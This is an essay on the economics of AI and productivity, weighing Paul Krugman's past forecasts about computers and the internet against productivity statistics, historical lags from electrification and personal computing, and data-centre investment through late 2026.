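Krugman made both of his mistakes in the 1990s by extrapolating from recent growth. He doubted the boom while growth was slow, then expected fast growth to last once it arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation on American data since 1948 and found that labour productivity growth in one decade explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in growth in the next. Slow growth since 2004 is therefore very weak evidence that AI will fail, and a few good years would be weak evidence that it will keep succeeding.

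### Free goods

The most common defence of the internet's record is that GDP leaves out most of what people get from it. Brynjolfsson pointed out to Krugman that Americans spend about eight and a half hours a day looking at screens, often at things that cost them nothing. He and his colleagues have developed a measure, GDP-B, that tries to count the benefit to consumers even when the price is zero. He puts this benefit at trillions of dollars.

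Krugman accepts that the statistics miss real gains, including his own pleasure in watching live music on YouTube, but he answers that they always have. GDP did not directly count the fall in infant mortality that came with better sanitation, or the cleaner air after 1970. He also asks whether we are sure that the washing machine made less difference than broadband. About one in five American households had a washing machine around 1920, and by 1970 almost all had one or could use one.

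I think Krugman has the stronger argument, at least about the slowdown. GDP counts the price people paid for a washing machine but not the extra they would have been willing to pay. Adding the full benefit of free digital goods to today's output, without doing the same for washing machines, would make recent growth look faster than it was. The measurement error would also have to be large to explain the slowdown. If growth had continued at 2.8 per cent after 2004 instead of falling to 1.3, statisticians would have been missing output worth about 19 per cent of the measured total by 2016. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite four studies, using different methods and data, which all found that mismeasurement was not the main cause of the slowdown. Brynjolfsson told Krugman that it may not be the biggest part of the explanation.

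### A second wave?

A different reply is that the productivity gains from computers were only half complete in 2004. Syverson (2013), in *Will History Repeat Itself?*, compared labour productivity growth in the IT era with growth during electrification. He found that growth in the electrical era also slowed, at roughly the same stage as the 2004–12 slowdown, and then sped up again.

This is a problem for anyone who assumes that a technology boom naturally lasts ten years. But it is only one precedent, and Syverson drew the parallel eight years into the recent slowdown. By March 2025 Krugman was counting twenty years of slowdown, a period that included most of the spread of broadband and the whole history of the iPhone.

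AI may turn out to be the resumption that Syverson's comparison suggests. Whether Krugman's disappointment with computers was premature would then depend partly on how we classify AI. It was premature if AI counts as a later stage of computing, because the computer boom was then only the first of two. If we count AI as a new technology, the computer's payoff lasted about ten years.

### The fax machine

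Krugman's critics often cite his 1998 prediction that the internet's growth would soon slow drastically because "most people have nothing to say to each other", and that by 2005 or so its effect on the economy would clearly be "no greater than the fax machine's". In his April 2023 column he said this came from a throwaway piece he still didn't remember writing for the magazine The Red Herring. He agreed that he had obviously been wrong about the internet petering out, but asked how wrong he had been about its economic impact.

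The economist Noah Smith returned to the prediction in October 2026. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026), he calls Krugman the greatest economics writer in the world but thinks he has "a blind spot" about the value of new technologies. He points out that America was already well into the IT boom when Krugman wrote about the fax machine, and that the internet helped companies reorganise their supply chains and find customers and workers. He also cites estimates of large gains to consumers from online shopping. Another of his examples is a 2011 blog post in which Krugman wrote that American kitchens had not changed much since 1957, which leaves out the countertop microwave and the food processor.

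Krugman's defence of his 1998 comparison between the internet and the fax machine is weaker than his case against the internet boom. Growth over 25 years may show that the internet did less than enthusiasts hoped, but he never estimates what the fax machine did, and it's hard to believe the two were comparable. Smith's criticism doesn't challenge the growth figures. Smith himself writes that the IT boom only temporarily interrupted the stagnation that began in the 1970s, which is very close to Krugman's view.

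Smith mainly criticized a more recent essay in which Krugman argued that AI does nothing for most Americans and that companies had never spent so much money to create so few jobs. Smith replied that construction employment had risen since late 2022 and that Krugman had basically ignored what AI does for consumers and public finances. Krugman could be wrong about who benefits from the AI boom today and still be right that the productivity gains will be late or short-lived.

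Krugman's record gives some reason to discount his pessimism about particular inventions, but less reason to discount his general warning about forecasts based on inventions. That warning rests mainly on the period after the Second World War.

### The post-war boom

From 1948 to 1973, output per hour grew by 2.9 per cent a year, fast enough to double in about 25 years. Growth during the computer boom roughly matched that pace, but for only nine years, and TFP grew more slowly than it had after the war. Yet Krugman pointed out in his first column on AI that no radically new technology seemed to be behind the post-war growth.

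In *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article*, a reply to a review of his 2016 book, Gordon notes that total factor productivity has grown since 1970 at only about a third of its rate between 1920 and 1970. He credits the earlier growth to the great inventions of the late nineteenth century.

If Gordon is right, the lag between invention and growth would be about 25 years for computers and well over 50 for some of the gains from the internal combustion engine. With lags that vary this much, we cannot use an invention to predict when the next boom will come, even though we can trace almost any past boom to some earlier invention.

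Triplett's list includes another reason why new inventions are a poor guide to growth. Growth is a percentage, so a richer economy needs more innovation to grow at the same rate. Suppose an economy with 100 products gains 10 new ones in a year, while an economy with 1,000 products gains 50. People in the larger economy see five times as many new products, but their range of products grows by 5 per cent instead of 10. They could easily feel they were living through a revolution while growth was slowing.

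AI will also not be the only influence on productivity. Labour productivity growth fell by 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points after 1973, depending on whose figures we use for the later years, and 25 years later Triplett still called this an unsolved puzzle. Goldman's forecast for AI is a gain of about 1.4 points. Another unexplained fall of that size could cancel the whole gain, while an unexplained rise at the right time could be mistaken for it.

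## Evidence on AI since 2022: does the pattern hold, and how long a delay does it imply?

### Counting forward from past lags

By Krugman's dates, electric motors and the microprocessor each took about 25 years to pay off. The same lag after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put AI's payoff in 2047. Krugman forecasts it for the 2030s, a lag of only 8 to 17 years.

The 25-year lag depends on where the count starts. In *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*, a conversation recorded in June 2025, Krugman used David's longer count of around 40 years for electricity. The lag for computers can also be much shorter if the count starts with the personal computer instead of the microprocessor. Brynjolfsson reminded Krugman that Time magazine had made the computer its "machine of the year" for 1982, only 13 years before the boom began. ChatGPT is more like the personal computer than the microprocessor, because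 ordinary people could use it at once.

The starting date for AI is just as debatable. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, but Azhar told Krugman that AI labs had begun training models on whole tasks, as well as on text, only in about the past year and a half. The table adds each lag to each starting date.

| Precedent | Lag in years | From the transformer (2017) | From ChatGPT (2022) | From task training (2025) |
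|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations to the 1920s | 40 | 2057 | 2062 | 2065 |
| Motors, or the microprocessor | 25 | 2042 | 2047 | 2050 |
| Personal computer to 1995 | 13 | 2030 | 2035 | 2038 |

Depending on which historical precedent AI follows, the delay would end between 2030 and 2065. Krugman's estimate of the 2030s fits the personal computer well but the other precedents badly, and we can't tell from history which one to use.

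All of these dates are for a rise in output, not for when AI will be able to do a particular job. A motor could drive a textile mill in 1883, about forty years before factory productivity took off. Something similar may be happening now. In June 2025 Krugman thought AI could write basic code but presumably not the most sophisticated kind. A year later he told Azhar that even sceptics had to admit it had "leapt over all of the previous barriers", and they agreed that the gains weren't yet in the productivity numbers. Someone who expects AI to be able to do most office work by 2030 could without contradiction expect little extra output before the 2040s, unless AI also shortens the reorganisation.

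### Krugman's doubts about the analogy

Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, asked Krugman whether AI would follow electricity, with effects that are larger but slower than most people think. Krugman said that in principle this should be his view. But his impression was that "what we're actually seeing on AI is not that story", because companies were rushing to adopt AI before anyone had proved it useful. He complained that search engines had got worse because their owners were so eager to add AI, which took him extra work to turn off. He also doubted Amazon's announcement that AI would let it cut a lot of jobs, since most of its 1.1 million workers move goods around warehouses.

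In David's account, electric motors were useful early on, but owners were slow to switch because their old factories still worked. Krugman was describing firms that buy readily without knowing what they are buying. Both accounts predict a lot of new technology and few visible gains at first, but only David's gives a reason to expect gains later.

By June 2026, when he told Azhar it felt like a Solow moment, Krugman was closer to David's view again. Azhar answered with the history of electrification, but he also gave a simpler explanation, that firms and consumers still spend very little on AI. His team had added up what customers pay, without double-counting money that OpenAI passes on to Microsoft for servers, and found a total of $90 billion in the year to May 2026, including $60 billion in the United States. The US spending is about 0.2 per cent of a $32 trillion economy. Even if each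 of those dollars had produced three dollars of extra output, the total would be less than 0.6 per cent of GDP, and only the increase on the previous year would count as growth.

Economists explained the original Solow paradox in much the same way, noting that computers were a tiny part of the capital stock. Low spending is probably the best explanation of AI's missing gains so far, but it won't work for long. Spending on AI had reached an annual rate of $150 billion by the end of May, and Azhar says that revenues must double "again and again" to cover the industry's commitments. If Americans still account for two-thirds of the total, three more doublings would take their spending to $800 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of today's GDP. If productivity still hadn't risen by then, low spending could not be the reason.

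Azhar's figures for revenue per employee are less helpful. Besides Anthropic, he cited Google and Meta, at $2 million to $2.5 million, and Mercor, at about $7 million. Krugman's objection about capital applies to all of them. Mercor also supplies AI labs with thousands of contractors, who do much of the work but don't count as employees. And both Mercor and Anthropic earn their money from the AI boom, so we can learn little from their revenue about what an ordinary company gains by using AI.

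### The productivity figures

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It grew by 2.1 per cent over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in the previous three quarters must therefore have averaged only about 1.6 per cent at an annual rate.

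The longer averages in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (March 2026). The 2025 figure is a later revision, which Used Car News reprinted in *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947–2025 | 2.2 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 |
| 2022 | −1.5 |
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.1 |
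| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Productivity growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, clearly faster than in the 2010s but only about as fast as the average since 1947. If we include the fall in 2022, the average is 1.4 per cent, no better than before the pandemic. Growth was highest in 2024, so it has not risen along with the use of AI.

These figures cannot show what AI contributed. The bureau says they reflect the combined effects of many influences, including technology, capital investment, managerial skill and how fully firms use their capacity. The economists interviewed in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) attributed the recent strong productivity growth to robust output and slow growth in hours, and didn't mention AI. But labour productivity is output per hour, so their explanation is partly true by definition,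 and AI could be one reason that firms are hiring so little.

Brynjolfsson thinks the gains are already visible. Carrigan (2026), in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying*, quotes the case he made in the Financial Times in February. The government had just revised payroll growth down by about 403,000 jobs, while GDP had grown at a rate of 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025. More output from fewer workers means higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson put productivity growth for the year at about 2.7 per cent. The Decoder adds that this was nearly double the 1.4 per cent average of the past decade, and that he took it as a sign the economy was moving from the "investment phase" of the J-curve into a "harvest phase".

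Later data only partly supported Brynjolfsson. The bureau revised hours down and raised its productivity figure for 2024 as a result. But it also lowered its estimate of fourth-quarter growth in business output from 2.6 per cent to 1.5 per cent. It put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1 per cent, which is 0.7 percentage points above the same 1.4 per cent average and about half the acceleration Brynjolfsson estimated.

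His argument also needs a reason to credit AI with the acceleration. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on productivity growth has been small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that were at work before generative AI spread, though their paper is based mostly on work done by June. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was also unconvinced. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted him as writing, "Maybe there is a J‑curve effect for AI", and then, "Maybe not." In October, Apollo's chief economist still saw "no signs of AI boosting productivity growth", according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026).

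Brynjolfsson may well win his bet with Gordon anyway. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* ties the bet to average productivity growth of 1.8 per cent in the 2020s, and the average since late 2019 is comfortably above that. But three of those years came before ChatGPT, so he could win even if generative AI contributed little. If he is right that generative AI is already raising productivity, the delay was about three years, which would make electrification a very poor guide to its timing.

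### What firms report

Surveys of firms measure AI use more directly than national figures do. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, though most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?* (Solis, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 90 per cent of companies were raising their AI budgets despite disappointing returns. In the same survey, 44 per cent planned to pay for new AI projects with savings from earlier automation programmes, which had often saved less than expected.

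Azhar found much the same among about 30 finance businesses in New York. All planned to spend more on AI the following year, but none could point to an improvement of even a tenth of a per cent from their spending so far. Just under 30 per cent of S&P 500 companies have told investors about a generative AI project with a measurable result, but Azhar noted that they are under pressure to report such results.

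Solis also cites a Financial Times report on nearly 22,000 American companies, in which the heaviest investors in AI had increased their white-collar headcount by 10.2 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that AI is eliminating office jobs. It isn't evidence of higher productivity, because we would also need to know how much more those companies produced. Companies that are already growing can also afford both more staff and more AI.

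The best evidence of gains comes from particular kinds of work. Brynjolfsson told Krugman in 2025 that companies were measuring clear improvements in call centres, software and sales. Such gains are easier to credit to AI, since a company can compare similar workers with and without it, but they may not make much difference to the whole firm. Krugman raised a version of this problem with Azhar, who had reported that the number of lines of code had risen sharply while the number of usable applications had not. Azhar was not surprised, because people are encouraged to write code that nobody needs when it is easy to produce.

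### The investment boom

The effect of AI on investment is much easier to see. In *AI Versus Everything Else*, published in October, Krugman (2026) compared business investment in information processing and software with all other investment, each as a share of GDP. Since the start of 2023, the tech share has risen and the other has fallen. He concluded that spending on data centres was crowding out other investment, mainly by raising interest rates, but also by using up scarce electricity and memory chips.

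High interest rates discourage spending on chips less than spending on buildings, because chips lose their value so fast. If a chip loses 30 per cent of its value each year and its owner pays 4 per cent interest, owning it costs 34 per cent of its price a year. Raising the interest rate by two percentage points increases that cost by about 6 per cent. For a building that loses 3 per cent of its value a year, the same rise takes the annual cost from 7 per cent of its price to 9 per cent, an increase of about 29 per cent.

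When Krugman made the same comparison for the 1990s, he found no crowding out. Other investment rose along with spending on technology, because the boom was in effect paid for by large inflows of money from abroad. There is no sign of such inflows now.

If he is right, the computer boom is an overly optimistic precedent for AI in at least one respect. Workers in the late 1990s got computers in addition to other new equipment and buildings. Today some data centres are replacing factories and offices that firms would otherwise have built, and AI has to make up for that loss before it raises output per hour.

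Krugman's charts don't prove that AI caused the fall in other investment, though. Government borrowing also pushes up interest rates, and in June he told Azhar he was surprised that the AI boom and "massive budget deficits" together had not pushed them higher. Real interest rates were then about 2 per cent, against about 4 per cent at the peak of the 1990s boom. By October long-term rates had risen sharply, and he considered AI the main cause.

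### Can AI speed up the reorganisation?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods can improve quickly while adoption remains slow, because organisations have to change their rules and habits. Like Krugman, they cite the electrification of factories as a precedent.

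The counterargument is that AI, unlike a motor in a factory, may be able to redesign the office where it is used. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024), expecting AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that a firm could use much like a new employee, without reorganising first. Wolf argued more modestly to Krugman that electricity meant changing every factory, but a manager can simply ask AI the questions that used to go to a law clerk or a mid-level consultant.

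Several of David's reasons for the long delay seem weaker for AI. An office doesn't need a new building to use AI, and a small firm can subscribe without buying its own data centre. An AI system can also draft new procedures for thousands of firms at once, whereas the architects of electric factories learned one site at a time.

But drafting a procedure is only part of reorganising. Azhar pointed out that a marketing manager in a large company has to follow its rules and plans and work with many other teams, so changing how the work is done is much harder for that manager than for a barbershop owner. AI could show such a company how to cut five approvals to one, but the people who give the other four would still have to agree. Azhar also compared large companies today with Ford at Highland Park, which couldn't buy what it needed because no supplier was yet thinking in those terms.

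His own AI agent shows the promise and limits of the technology in June. He asked it why electricity had taken 35 years to raise productivity, and it set up sub-agents to search the academic papers he had collected. The agent could work alone for six or seven hours, but something broke every four or five days.

A lag shorter than 25 years seems likely, because firms don't have to wait for their buildings to wear out before reorganising around AI. But a three-year lag would require most firms to have reorganised already, and the spending figures and surveys don't yet show them doing so quickly.

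### A level effect or a growth effect?

Baily and colleagues concluded in 2025 that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention that improves the process of inventing. They found this encouraging for productivity, but warned that generative AI's contribution to growth would depend on how quickly firms adopted it, and adoption has historically taken a long time. Carollo and colleagues agree that AI appears to be a general-purpose technology.

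The computer was also a general-purpose technology, so the case for a longer boom this time rests mostly on what AI does for research. Wolf gave Krugman the example of Google DeepMind's Nobel Prize-winning work on protein folding, a problem Wolf thought humans could not have solved on their own.

Even if AI doubles the amount of research that scientists can do, it might not raise growth permanently. Technical progress could be twice as fast from then on if new discoveries stay as hard to make as the last ones. But if discoveries get harder as scientists use up the easier ones, the extra growth will fade unless AI keeps getting better at research.

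The best-known forecasts mostly leave this question out. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula for TFP, which essentially multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI cuts costs by 15 per cent on tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy, TFP rises by 0.75 per cent. Acemoglu's estimate was about 0.7 per cent over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate was about 0.7 percentage points every year. The results differ roughly tenfold, but both are estimates of savings on existing tasks, which stop adding to growth once firms have made them.

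### The 2023 forecast so far

Krugman claimed in a 2023 column that AI was probably a story for the 2030s. The column was mainly about productivity, but as a forecast about investment the claim was wrong within about three years. By October 2026 he was writing that crowding out was "happening right now". Carollo and colleagues also describe a sharp rise in data-centre investment and rising memory-chip prices, and find that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

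Krugman's forecast has held up so far on productivity. Productivity growth of 2.1 per cent is ordinary by post-war standards, and nobody has shown that AI accounts for much of it. But this supports only his claim that little would happen in the first few years. It is still unclear whether the gains will come in the 2030s.

A crash in AI investment wouldn't settle that question either. In November Jared Bernstein told Krugman that AI was probably a bubble but also likely to raise productivity significantly. The dot-com bubble burst in 2000, but productivity kept growing quickly until 2004.
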